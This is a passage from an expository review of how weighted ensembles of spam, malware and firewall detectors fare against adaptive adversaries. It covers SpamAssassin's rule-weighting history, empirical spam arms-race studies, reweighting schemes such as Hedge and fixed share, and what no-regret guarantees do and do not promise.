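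Evenly spread weights cannot help once the attacker can imitate harmless apps closely enough. After many changes, the malware in the experiment had almost the same pattern of features as harmless apps. Demontis and colleagues concluded that no learning method could then separate the two accurately, and that the remedy would be features that are harder to manipulate.

### Firewall rules in 2025

More recent evidence on capping is mixed. Floris, Scano and colleagues (2025), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, studied ModSecurity, an open-source website firewall, using 62 of its rules for detecting SQL injection. This attack slips database commands into a request to a website. As in SpamAssassin, each rule that fires adds points to a total. Experts give each rule between 2 and 5 points, so no rule counts more than two and a half times as much as another.

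In this experiment, a program rewrote the attacks themselves, unlike in the spam experiment. It altered capital letters, spaces, comments and number formats without changing what the commands did, and kept the alterations that lowered the firewall's confidence. It could make up to 2,000 attempts per attack. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with all 62 rules in use.

| Weights | Generated queries, no attack | Generated queries, under attack | Recorded traffic, no attack | Recorded traffic, under attack |
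|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by experts | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| Support vector machine | 86.8% | 63.0% | 99.4% | 70.7% |
| Capped support vector machine | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

"Under attack" means that the program rewrote the malicious requests to evade that particular set of weights. The experts' weights, though close to equal, did worst in every column, probably because rules that often fire on harmless requests counted almost as much as good ones. To keep false alarms at 1%, the firewall then needs a high threshold, and malicious requests exceed it by less. The top-k bound limits how far a score can fall, but the score also has to start well above the threshold to stay above it.

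Capping raised the detection rate under attack from 70.7% to 98.3% on the recorded traffic, but lowered it from 63.0% to 58.7% on the generated queries. When Floris and colleagues used a smaller selection of the rules on the generated queries, capping raised the rate from 59.9% to 76.7%.

The top-k bound assumes that the adversary can evade any k detectors, which was not true of the firewall rules. The rewriting program could evade more than a third of them, but it had no effect on some others and accidentally triggered a few that the original attack had not. A support vector machine without the cap had put most of its positive weight on rules that the program could evade. The cap limits the weight on each rule, whether or not an attacker can evade it.

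The best limit on the weights also depends on how the adversary changes the features. Capping the weights suits an adversary who changes a few features completely, as when a detector stops firing. The usual penalty on the squared weights works better against small changes to many features at once. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* recommends more generally that designers match the penalty to the kind of evasion attack.

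### Guarantees for more complex detectors

Another approach uses the fact that some changes are easy to make in only one direction. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses monotonic classifiers, whose scores never fall when a feature increases. In a weighted vote, this means no negative weights, so an attacker gains nothing by padding malware with innocent-looking features. But attackers can at least partly modify almost every feature of malware, so monotonicity on the raw features is not enough. The paper proves that any classifier robust to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic one on suitably transformed features. Its method, ERDALT, learns the transformation and the classifier together.

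For a weighted vote, checking whether an item can survive k evasions takes only a subtraction, but more complex classifiers need other methods. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes one that randomly alters groups of features, both in training and when the detector examines a file. It then calculates a lower bound on the detector's confidence and estimates how much random alteration each file can undergo with its verdict still guaranteed. The method made detectors more robust to artificial noise and to malware that rewrites its own code, but the experiments did not include attackers who keep changing their strategy.

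## How did spammers respond to detectors whose scores were public?

Because SpamAssassin's scores are public, spammers could evade its most heavily weighted tests first, as in Biggio and colleagues' simulation. In archives of real spam, about half of the techniques that SpamAssassin looked for died out within a few years, but others persisted or even spread after the filter began to detect them. Showing that spammers dropped a technique because of the filter is much harder than showing that it died out, since spam also changes for other reasons.

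### Which techniques died out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran SpamAssassin on spam from a public archive and tracked how often each test fired each month. They sorted the tests into three groups. In the *extinction* group, the share of spam triggering a test fell to zero or nearly zero during the study. In the *coexistence* group, a steady share of spam kept triggering the test until the end, even though the filter could detect the technique. They called the remaining tests *complex* because their trends were mixed or fluctuated strongly.

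Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, using 169,274 spam messages from a private mail server and a system with about 3,000 school users, both in South Africa. They describe the collection as covering five years, but its dates run only from July 2003 to August 2007.

| Group | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
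| Coexistence | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

Irwin and Friedman's figures don't support their conclusion that extinction becomes more prominent over a longer period, or their suggestion that every technique dies out eventually. The share of extinct tests was almost the same in both studies, while the share of coexisting tests more than doubled.

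Some of the difference probably comes from the method. Pu and Webb had not published their rule for sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. A test gained points for each month in which it fired, and later months counted for far more. If it didn't fire in the final month, it lost 1,000 points, which its points from earlier months could not offset. The collection averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a test that fires on one message in 3,000 would, by chance, not fire in an average final month about a third of the time. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, which had only 383 tests in common. Irwin and Friedman considered the comparison severely limited.

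### Old filters on new spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, also accounted for changes in the filter. They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million messages collected between 1998 and 2010 by spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. They used only the tests that examine the message itself, because they could not reconstruct earlier years' blocklists.

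SpamAssassin's developers replaced tests quickly. Of the 655 tests in the October 2002 release, 347 were gone by July 2003. These updates may have only kept pace with the spammers. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), a student project, found that the filter's effectiveness did not change substantially over two years as both the filter and spam evolved.

The tests introduced in each SpamAssassin release except the newest matched less and less spam after that release came out. Most of the individual techniques also became rarer once SpamAssassin could detect them, but some became more common. The table shows some of the largest changes in each direction.

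| What the test looks for | First release with the test | Share of spam before release | Share of spam after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
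| Sending computer that gives four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The last two rows may have more to do with how spammers sent mail than how they wrote it. In these years they were moving to *botnets*, networks of infected computers under remote control, many of them in people's homes. A spammer who gained thousands of free senders this way could accept triggering one more test.

Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases detected them. One group, 36% of the total, got past most of the older releases, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught about 99% of it. This group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Even the older releases detected another group, about 20% of the total, fairly well.

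Guerra and colleagues concluded that a filter faces many adversaries at different stages of development. Some spammers adopt new techniques early, while others use old mailing software or still believe that their old methods work. In 2010 the 2009 release matched the most tests on 60% of spam, but the 2007 release matched more on over 15%, and even older releases matched more on some of the rest. Developers who remove old tests to make room for new ones can therefore let old spam back in. The researchers suggested combining old and new filters in an ensemble.

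### Declines that the filter may not have caused

Guerra and colleagues took the decline after each release as a sign that spammers notice detection and change their tactics. But developers write tests for techniques that are common at the time, and a technique at its peak will usually become rarer whether or not anyone detects it. Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compete with, performed best on spam from the year before it came out. One would expect this pattern if the developers had simply fitted each release to the latest spam.

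The timing also doesn't fit the usual explanation for one of the best-known examples of extinction. Spammers used HTML, the formatting code of web pages, to hide words from filters. Pu and Webb attributed the slow decline of this technique from the end of 2003 to better filters. Guerra and colleagues agreed, because SpamAssassin's tests for it first appeared in version 3.0.0. But that version came out in 2004, so it can't have started the decline, though other filters may have caused it. Hines (2009), in *Vintage Spam Recipes*, later reported that researchers at the security company Symantec were again seeing spam with its content hidden in HTML attachments.

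The sharpest drop in the study came after the January 2007 release, which was the best of the six on more than 65% of spam from 2006 but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. Part of this apparent rapid reaction by spammers may be a change in how the study's archive collected spam. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) reports that one of the archive's spam traps received an increasing flood of mail in 2006, most of it duplicates, and that the archive's owner then disabled the trap.

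The business of sending spam can also change abruptly. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) describes a mailing system that its makers sold as a service. Stern's employer, the email security company IronPort, estimated that the system sent 60% of the world's spam at its peak. In November 2008 the company hosting its control servers lost its internet connection, and spam volumes immediately fell by two thirds. Volumes recovered by early February 2009, then fell again after Microsoft released a tool that removed the system's software from infected computers. Any pattern peculiar to Reactor Mailer would have faded, returned and faded again without any spammer reacting to a filter.

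Studies of the messages' wording disagree about how fast spam changes. Wang and colleagues found that the most popular topic changed often after 2004. Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan (2004), who analysed 2,500 messages and considered the volatility of spam a myth. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained each classifier on one year's spam and tested it on the other years from 2000 to 2016. The classifier from 2000 lost accuracy quickly after 2001, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on every year. This is weak evidence that spam changed little, because the legitimate mail came from Enron in every test, and a classifier could score well just by learning to recognise it.

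### A public rule that lasted

In 2005 SpamAssassin's developers discussed how long a rule, their word for a test, could stay effective once it was public. One of them, Justin Mason, answered in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* with the history of a single rule. That rule looked for a certain format of MIME boundary, a string that mail software inserts to separate the parts of a message. It matched 17.46% of the spam in the project's collection and no legitimate mail.

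Because the rule had no false alarms, the log-odds formula would give it infinite weight whenever it fired. A well-informed spammer should therefore have evaded it before almost any other rule. Recipients never see the boundary, so changing it would not have weakened the sales pitch.

The rule entered the project's public source code on 16 May 2004 and appeared in a release in mid-September. Mason plotted its matches from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about as effective for the four months when only the source code was public, then declined slowly after the release. In May 2005, a year after publication, it still matched a good portion of spam.

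Keeping this rule secret would have gained the developers little, at most preventing the slow decline after September. But Mason chose it to illustrate that some very successful rules last, so its history is weak evidence of how long public rules usually last. Subject lines in capitals, by contrast, almost disappeared. Part of the difference may be that any spammer can retype a subject line, whereas changing a MIME boundary may require new software. This can't explain all of it, because invalid Outlook message IDs also come from software and became just as rare.

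### Why many spammers did not react

Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated mailing software and could not get updates. Spammers who rented a system such as Reactor Mailer similarly depended on its makers. They could supply new messages and address lists, but the makers wrote the software that sent them. All computers infected with a given version of that software opened connections in the same distinctive way, which Stern and his colleagues used to count them for much of 2008. Shared software can thus delay adaptation for a long time, but it can also make adaptation sudden, because one update changes every customer's mail at once.

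Mason's other guess was that SpamAssassin was not an important enough target, compared with a large provider such as AOL. Suppose a spammer sends one message to each of a million addresses, and SpamAssassin protects 3% of them and blocks 90% of the spam sent to those. Evading it completely would get 27,000 more messages through. Completely evading a provider that had 30% of the addresses and blocked the same share of spam would get 270,000 more through. A rule's weight within SpamAssassin matters little to a spammer who has no reason to evade SpamAssassin.

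Even the 27,000 is optimistic, because operators choose different thresholds and run different releases, and the built-in text classifier learns from local mail. A message that gets past one copy of SpamAssassin may be caught by another. A large campaign also meets many filters besides SpamAssassin. *On the Spam Campaign Trail* (Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, 2008) estimated that one campaign sent mail to around 400 million addresses in three weeks.

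### Spammers who tested their mail

That campaign came from the Storm botnet, whose operators adapted to filters. Kreibich and colleagues connected their own machines to the botnet between November 2007 and February 2008 and recorded the instructions it distributed. They found test campaigns and email accounts that the operators used to check whether new message templates got past filters. This is much better evidence of targeted adaptation than a declining trend in an archive, because it shows the spammers measuring a filter's response. Keeping the weights secret can slow such testing but can't prevent it.

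The researchers also saw more than 22,000 distinct templates, far more than the number of campaigns, and took this as a sign that the operators constantly adjusted their messages to evade filters. This evidence is weaker because templates can vary for other reasons. Graham-Cumming (2003) wrote in *The Spammer's Compendium* that spammers seemed to have noticed his naive Bayes filter and similar programs and had begun to respond, but this is also weaker evidence because it was only his impression.

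Storm also faced obstacles other than message content. Its computers delivered mail to only about one in six of the addresses they tried. Most of the failures they reported came before they had sent the text of the message, so better wording would not have prevented them. Only 4% came at the stage of sending the text. The reports can't show how many of the delivered messages a filter then moved to the spam folder.

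### Spam rewritten by language models

Language models remove some obstacles to adaptation, since a spammer with little skill and outdated mailing software can now get a new version of a message in seconds. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or other private information. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) compared how detectors handled these emails before and after the language model GPT-4o rephrased them. The detectors were Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, the commercial product Proofpoint, three trained classifiers and five language models.

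Comparing two versions of the same email measures how much a filter depends on wording, but not how many spammers rewrite their mail or whether they keep revising it until it gets through. Answering those questions would take a study of recent mail like that of Guerra and colleagues. Even then, a change in wording might only show that spammers had adopted a convenient writing tool.

Rewriting a message is most dangerous to an ensemble that relies heavily on the text. It could weaken the nine strongest tests in Biggio and colleagues' experiment at once, because they share a text classifier. Rewriting does not change the MIME boundary, the name of the sending computer or whether the server is on a blocklist.

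Spammers also still have to state their offer. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) includes an AI-generated advertisement for an invented shop. The English is fluent, but the subject line reads "50% OFF on all products" and the text offers a free gift. The word "free" was already among the strongest signs of spam in the mail from 2000 and 2001 that Bhuthegowda examined.

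## Does reweighting restore accuracy after the adversary moves?

An operator who finds spam getting past the most heavily weighted detector can recompute the weights from newer labelled mail. This *reweighting* restores some of the lost accuracy if other detectors still work. But it takes time and labels, and it removes weight from a detector that may work again as soon as the adversary changes tactics.

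### Scoring detectors on the newest items

One way to keep weights current is to ignore old results. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2003), in *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers*, divided a stream of items into blocks of equal size. Their accuracy-weighted ensemble does the following each time a new labelled block is complete:

1. Train a new classifier on the block.
2. Compute each older classifier's mean squared error on the block. This is the average of (1 − f)², where f is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
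3. Set each classifier's weight to the error of random guessing minus its own error. With two equally common classes, random guessing has an error of 0.25.
4. Drop any classifier that does no better than guessing, and keep the K heaviest of the rest.

Suppose the five detectors from the earlier example, with accuracies of 95, 80, 75, 70 and 70%, each give their own accuracy as the probability that a verdict is correct. Their weights under this rule are 0.20, 0.09, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04. If the adversary then evades the 95% detector, that detector rates every harmful item as 95% likely to be harmless. Its error is 0.475 in a block where half the items are harmful, so the ensemble drops it after one block.

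Wang and colleagues tested accuracy-weighted ensembles on artificial data in which the boundary between the classes kept moving. With blocks of 1,000 items, an ensemble of eight decision trees had an error rate of 10.5%, compared with 14.7% for a single tree trained on the same eight blocks. They also tested the method on 5 million credit card transactions from one year, measuring the fraud recovered minus $90 per investigation. With blocks of 12,000 transactions, this net recovery was $289,129 for the ensemble of eight and $215,692 for the single classifier. Because the transactions had already been recorded, the fraudsters could not react to the ensemble, though they may have been reacting to the bank's own controls.

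The experiments also showed that blocks can be too large or too small. An ensemble can't respond to a change in the middle of a large block, and a small block gives each new classifier too little data to learn from.

### Adjusting weights after every item

Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, updated the ensemble after each labelled item instead. Their method starts with one classifier of weight 1. It halves the weight of any classifier that makes an error, then rescales all the weights so that the largest is 1. It removes any classifier whose weight is below 0.01. If the ensemble was wrong, it adds a new classifier with weight 1. Finally, it trains every classifier on the item. With these settings, a classifier is removed once it has made seven more errors than the best one, since seven halvings reduce 1 to 0.008.

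One of Kolter and Maloof's tests used a stream of 120 items in which the correct answer depended on colour, shape and size. The rule changed after 40 items and again after 80. By the end of each phase, the ensemble was almost as accurate as a classifier that started afresh at every change. Kolter and Maloof also used a professor's meeting schedule, Australian electricity prices and 26 datasets with no drift. They pointed out that the earlier study by Wang and colleagues had not measured performance over time as the correct answers changed. Neither study tested an adversary who altered the items in response to the ensemble.

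*Hedge* reweights a fixed set of detectors. Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced it in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, adapting an older voting rule to the general problem of dividing resources among several options. After every labelled item, Hedge multiplies each detector's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. A larger learning rate η reduces the weight more after each error, and an η of about 0.69 halves it.

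Hedge weights become far more uneven than log-odds weights. On ordinary data, the 95% detector averages 15 fewer errors per 100 items than the 80% detector. With η = 0.5, its weight after 100 items is about 1,800 (e^7.5) times the 80% detector's. It then has over 99.9% of the total weight, so an adversary who evades it defeats the whole ensemble until the weights change.

### The adversary moves again

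Reweighting also changes which detector is most worth evading. In the five-detector example with log-odds weights, evading the 95%-accurate detector reduced the detection rate from 96.0% to 29.4%. That detector now misses every harmful item but is still right on 95% of harmless ones, so its accuracy on an even mix is 47.5% and the operator sets its weight to zero.

The other four detectors have a total weight of 4.18, and an item needs more than half of it. The 80% detector and any one of the others are enough, as are the other three together. The detection rate is therefore

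0.80 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.30) + 0.20 × (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.70) = 85.6%

The adversary now drops the first trick and evades the 80% detector. The 95% detector works again but has no weight, so only the three weakest detectors can contribute to the vote. All three must fire to reach the threshold of half the total weight, which happens 36.8% of the time. The table continues the example with the threshold always at half the total weight.

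| Latest move | Detector with zero weight | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96.0% | 4% |
| Adversary evades the 95% detector | None | 29.4% | 4% |
| Operator reweights | 95% detector | 85.6% | 14% |
| Adversary evades the 80% detector instead | 95% detector | 36.8% | 14% |
| Operator reweights | 80% detector | 95.0% | 5% |
| Adversary evades the 95% detector again | 80% detector | 0% | 5% |
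| Operator reweights | 95% detector | 85.6% | 14% |

The last four rows repeat from here. The detection rate is zero at one point because the three weakest detectors have a combined weight of 2.79, just below the threshold, which is then 2.87. A slightly lower threshold would raise the rate to 36.8%, which is still poor.

The recovery to 85.6% also overstates the benefit of reweighting, because false alarms more than triple. If the operator raises the threshold from 2.09 to 2.6, an alarm requires at least three of the four remaining detectors to fire. The false-alarm rate then falls to 5.7%, but the detection rate falls to 71.8%. An equal vote of all five detectors, without reweighting, has the same detection rate during this attack and a false-alarm rate of 6.8%.

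Suppose the adversary sends the same number of harmful items with each trick. The reweighted ensemble catches an average of 90.3% of them while its weights are up to date and 18.4% while they are out of date. The equal vote catches an average of 75.0%. Reweighting catches more than the equal vote only if the weights are up to date for at least 79% of the harmful items. For that to happen, the adversary would have to keep using each trick for nearly five times as long as the operator needs to respond.

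Computing the weights over a longer period prevents the collapse. Over the whole cycle, the 95% detector is right on 71% of items and the 80% detector on 60%, so their log-odds weights are 0.91 and 0.41. The other three detectors have weights of 1.10, 0.85 and 0.85. Any three detectors have more than half the total weight, and no two do, so the ensemble makes the same decisions as an equal vote. It catches 71.8% of harmful items when the adversary evades the 95% detector and 78.3% when the adversary evades the 80% detector. An operator who always sets the weights from the latest block alone does much worse against a fast-moving adversary.

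It also helps to keep detectors that currently have no weight. Dynamic weighted majority would permanently remove the evaded detector and have to learn a replacement. *GOOWE* (2017) describes Learn++.NSE, which never discards a member. This is useful when old conditions return in cycles, though it uses more computing resources.

### How long the old weights last

Hedge has the opposite problem, because its memory can be too long. If one detector has made 100 fewer errors than another, the ratio of their weights is

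w₁/w₂ = exp(η × 100)

The weights become equal again only when the first detector has made 100 more errors than the second from that point on. The learning rate doesn't affect this number, because a higher rate makes the first detector's lead grow and shrink faster by the same factor.

The longer a detector's good record, the longer Hedge keeps favouring it after it stops working. The 95% detector makes 100 fewer errors than the 80% detector over about 670 labelled items. Once the adversary evades the 95% detector, that detector is wrong on 52.5% of an even mix of items, while the 80% detector is wrong on 20%, so the lead disappears after about 310 labelled items. After 10,000 ordinary items, the lead would be 1,500 errors and would take about 4,600 labelled items to disappear.

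Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, addressed this with an algorithm that competes with the best detector in each segment of a stream. Their *fixed share* method still keeps one weight per detector. A common form first applies the Hedge update and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then takes a small share α of the total and divides it equally among the n detectors:

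new weight = (1 − α) × rescaled weight + α/n

No weight can fall below α/n. With five detectors and α = 0.01, this floor is 0.002, so the largest weight can be at most about 500 times the smallest. With η = 0.5, each additional error by the leading detector reduces the ratio by a factor of e^0.5. The weights therefore meet after about

ln(500)/0.5 ≈ 12 errors

The actual number is slightly smaller because the other detectors receive a new share of the weight after every item. If they make no errors, they overtake the leader at its eleventh error. In the example above, allowing for the 80% detector's own errors, 12 extra errors correspond to about 40 labelled items instead of 310, however long the leader's good record was.

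The best α depends on how often the best detector changes, which the operator can't know in advance. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* proposes a way to tune α automatically, but its memory use grows with both the number of detectors and the length of the stream.

### What fast updating costs

Faster updates rely on fewer labels, so chance has more influence on the weights. The 80% detector makes no more errors than the 95% detector in about one in ten blocks of 20 items, compared with about one in a thousand blocks of 100. Short blocks also bring back infinite log-odds weights, since the 95% detector gets all 20 items right 36% of the time.

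Fast updating also gives the adversary an easy way to move the weights without falsifying any labels. Under the fixed-share settings above, a spammer could send a few dozen messages that evade the 95% detector. If recipients correctly report them as spam, that detector loses its weight. The spammer can then send the real campaign in a form that only the 95% detector would reliably catch.

False labels make the manipulation easier. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, replaced the labels of 40% of the training items in a stream of network traffic. The accuracy of Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble whose members each learn from a different resampling of the stream, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of decision trees, fell only from 94.2% to 83.9%. But the forest's scores before the attack match those of a classifier that gives every item the more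 common label, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust.

An adversary can also attack the decision to retrain, since some systems retrain only when they detect drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) considers poisoned items that imitate drift, and proposes a drift detector designed to reduce their influence.

### When labels arrive in time

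How fast an operator must update depends on what is changing. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, trained a filter on one month of a person's recorded mail and tested it on a later month. The filter ranked 0.02% of pairs of spam and legitimate messages in the wrong order when the training mail came from the month before the test, and 0.1 to 0.2% when the training mail was about six or seven months old. Monthly updates should be enough for change this slow, although none of the senders was responding to this particular filter.

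In the same experiments, updating the spam but keeping old legitimate mail increased errors faster than updating neither. Dates and server details allowed the filter to separate new messages from old ones instead of spam from legitimate mail. SpamAssassin's nightly scoring also combined recent spam with legitimate mail going back years, so a test that responds to such details could receive too high a score. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that mixing messages of different ages could help once they had removed these details.

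An adversary who tests items before sending them can move much faster than this. Storm's operators tested new spam templates against filters. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and modify the code until no scanner detects it. Reweighting can't help against the first wave of such malware, because no labelled example exists yet and none of those scanners detects it.

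Malware is also slow to label. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that experts must take a program apart by hand or run it at length in an isolated environment, and neither method scales to large numbers of programs. Spam is easier to label, but SpamAssassin's nightly scoring stopped in April 2026 for lack of legitimate mail.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes an ensemble that looks for signs of an attack in unlabelled items, to reduce the need for labels. It needed labels for fewer than 6% of items on average. It recovered quickly in experiments where a program generated the attacks by probing the classifier. The paper also points out that designers have some control over what adversaries do next through their choice of classifier.

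That control matters because reweighting can't help once harmful items look almost the same as harmless ones, as they eventually did in Demontis and colleagues' malware experiment. Sethi and Kantardzic argued that defenders should try to avoid driving adversaries to this point, even if that makes evasion slightly easier. A weighted vote has the same problem when the adversary finds a *shared blind spot*, a kind of harmful item that several detectors miss. If all the detectors miss it, no choice of positive weights will block it.

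### Tests from 2026

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on classifiers that learn from a stream of traffic from internet-connected devices. Evasion reduced the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging from 99.6% to 83.4%. Streaming Random Patches, which also gives each member a random subset of the features, fell only from 99.4% to 91.4%. This agrees with Biggio and colleagues' finding that random subsets can make an ensemble harder to evade.

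Both ensembles did better after adversarial training, in which they learned from both each item and an altered copy of it. Each was then 99.3% accurate without an attack and 98.5% accurate with one. But their accuracy during the stream was lower and less steady than that of the ordinary versions.

The attack in this experiment was weak because it never combined several small changes. It changed one feature at a time and kept a change only if that change alone produced an error. The researchers also used items that the ensembles had already learned from, and they froze the ensembles before attacking them. The results therefore show how much accuracy an attack removes before any update, but not how much an update would restore.

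*More Is Never Less* (2026) comes closer to testing a continuing contest. It retrains malware detectors every month from July 2022 to December 2024, while attackers modify the malware that the current version detects. In one setting, the modified malware never enters the training data. In another, it replaces the original malware in that data. Comparing the two settings separates the robustness of each month's detector from the effect of learning from attacks.

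*REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping up with drift and resisting evasion are largely separate problems. Over three years, regular retraining on newly labelled samples kept malware detectors current, while adversarial training made them hard to evade. With adversarial training alone, an attacker who knew everything about the detector succeeded 0.1% of the time. Adding ordinary retraining raised the attacker's success rate to 19.4%.

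Retraining on both ordinary and attacked samples reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.6%. On ordinary malware, the summary score for detection over time was only slightly lower, at 49.0 compared with 49.8 for ordinary retraining. These experiments updated whole detectors, but an ensemble's weights have the same problem. Weights computed from last month's ordinary labels are highest for the detectors that caught last month's items, even if the adversary can easily evade those detectors next.

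## What do no-regret guarantees promise against an adversary that adapts?

Hedge and similar reweighting rules come with theorems that limit an ensemble's *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best single detector in hindsight. These limits hold whatever items arrive and in whatever order. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) makes no probabilistic assumptions about the items or their labels, and *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gives bounds that "hold for any opponent". The theorems don't guarantee that an ensemble will keep working under attack, because if the adversary makes every detector fail, the ensemble can fail too and still have no regret.

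### The bound for a weighted vote

Littlestone and Warmuth's rule gives each of K detectors a starting weight of 1 and takes a weighted vote on every item. When the vote is wrong, the rule multiplies the weight of each detector that voted wrongly by β, a number between 0 and 1. If the best detector makes m errors, the ensemble's number of errors M satisfies

M ≤ [ln K + m × ln(1/β)] / ln[2/(1+β)]

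The proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best detector. Whenever the ensemble makes an error, detectors with at least half of the total weight were wrong, and their weights shrink by the factor β. The total therefore falls to at most (1+β)/2 of what it was. The best detector loses weight at most m times, so it still has at least β^m. Since one detector can't weigh more than all of them together,

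β^m ≤ K × [(1+β)/2]^M

and taking logarithms gives the bound.

With five detectors and β = 0.5, the ensemble makes at most 2.41m + 5.6 errors. With β = 0.9, the maximum is 2.05m + 31.4. As β approaches 1, the factor in front of m approaches 2, but the added term keeps growing.

The factor of two makes the bound useless against a strong attack. If the best detector misses 60% of harmful items, twice that is more than 100%, so the bound holds even if the ensemble misses everything. A spammer could cause this with tricks that each evade three of five detectors. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 catch the first message, 3 and 4 the second, 5 and 1 the third, 2 and 3 the fourth, and 4 and 5 the fifth. Each detector catches two of the five messages, but with β at 0.5 or 0.9, the two that catch a message never have half of the total weight, so the vote misses all five. The weights are then equal again,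 and the spammer can repeat the cycle.

### The bound for Hedge

An ensemble can avoid the factor of two by choosing one detector at random for each item, with probability proportional to its weight, and following that detector's verdict. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and T is the number of labelled items, Hedge's expected regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/8

The proof again compares the total weight with the best detector's weight. If Hedge's expected total loss is L, the total weight ends at no more than K × exp(−ηL + η²T/8). The best detector, with loss L*, ends with a weight of exp(−ηL*), which can't exceed that total. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the same bound and the learning rate that minimises it, η = √(8 ln K / T), for which

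regret ≤ √((T/2) × ln K)

With five detectors and 10,000 items, this is about 90 errors, or 0.9 percentage points. If every detector misses 60% of the items the adversary has adapted, Hedge can miss up to 60.9% of them under the theorem.

An operator who doesn't know T in advance can lower the learning rate as items arrive. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proved that the regret is then at most √(T ln K), or 127 errors in this example. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln K) growth rate in the worst case.

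A regret of 0.9 percentage points can also come with a large drop in detection. If only 500 of the 10,000 items are harmful, all 90 extra errors could be missed detections, which would lower the detection rate by 18 points. The detector with the fewest errors may not be useful either. A detector that the adversary evades completely and that raises no false alarms makes 500 errors, while one that catches 80% of harmful items and has a 6% false-alarm rate makes 670. The operator can correct for this by assigning a smaller loss to false alarms than to missed detections, since the theorem covers any losses between 0 and 1.

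The best single detector can also be a low standard to compare against. In the earlier reweighting example, the adversary alternated between evading the 95% detector and the 80% detector. The best single detector over the whole cycle is the 75% one, which is wrong on a quarter of an even mix of harmful and harmless items. The theorem therefore guarantees only that Hedge's error rate is at most 25.9% over 10,000 such items, while a plain majority vote of the five detectors has an error rate of 15.9%.

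Littlestone and Warmuth also proved a bound for streams in which the best detector changes. Their algorithm stops reducing a detector's weight once it falls below a small share of the total. With five detectors, β = 0.5 and a limit of 0.2% of the total, each change of tactic adds at most about 25 errors, on top of about 2.5 times the errors made by the best detector for each tactic. This bound is useful against an adversary who changes tactics occasionally.

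All of these bounds assume that the true label arrives after every item, so slow labels weaken the guarantee.

### A game between detectors and tactics

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed how to turn the relative guarantee into an absolute one. They described the contest as a table of losses, with a row for each detector and a column for each item the adversary might send. The adversary may see the ensemble's current probabilities before choosing a column, but not which detector the ensemble will draw.

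The *value* of this game is the lowest average loss that the ensemble can guarantee with fixed probabilities against an adversary who knows them. Freund and Schapire proved that the average loss of their rule, which is essentially Hedge, exceeds the value by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the game goes on, even if the ensemble doesn't know the table in advance.

The following table shows how much spam gets through when there are two perfect detectors and the spammer can evade one or both of them.

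| Detector used | Spammer evades A | Spammer evades B | Spammer evades both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the spammer has only the first two tactics, and the ensemble uses detector A with probability p. Evading A gets a share p of the spam through, and evading B gets 1 − p through. The spammer picks whichever is larger, so the ensemble does best with p = ½ and catches 50%. Over 10,000 messages, Hedge would let at most 50.6% through on average. If the spammer can evade both detectors with the same message, the value of the game is a loss of 100%, so Hedge satisfies the theorem even though it catches no spam.

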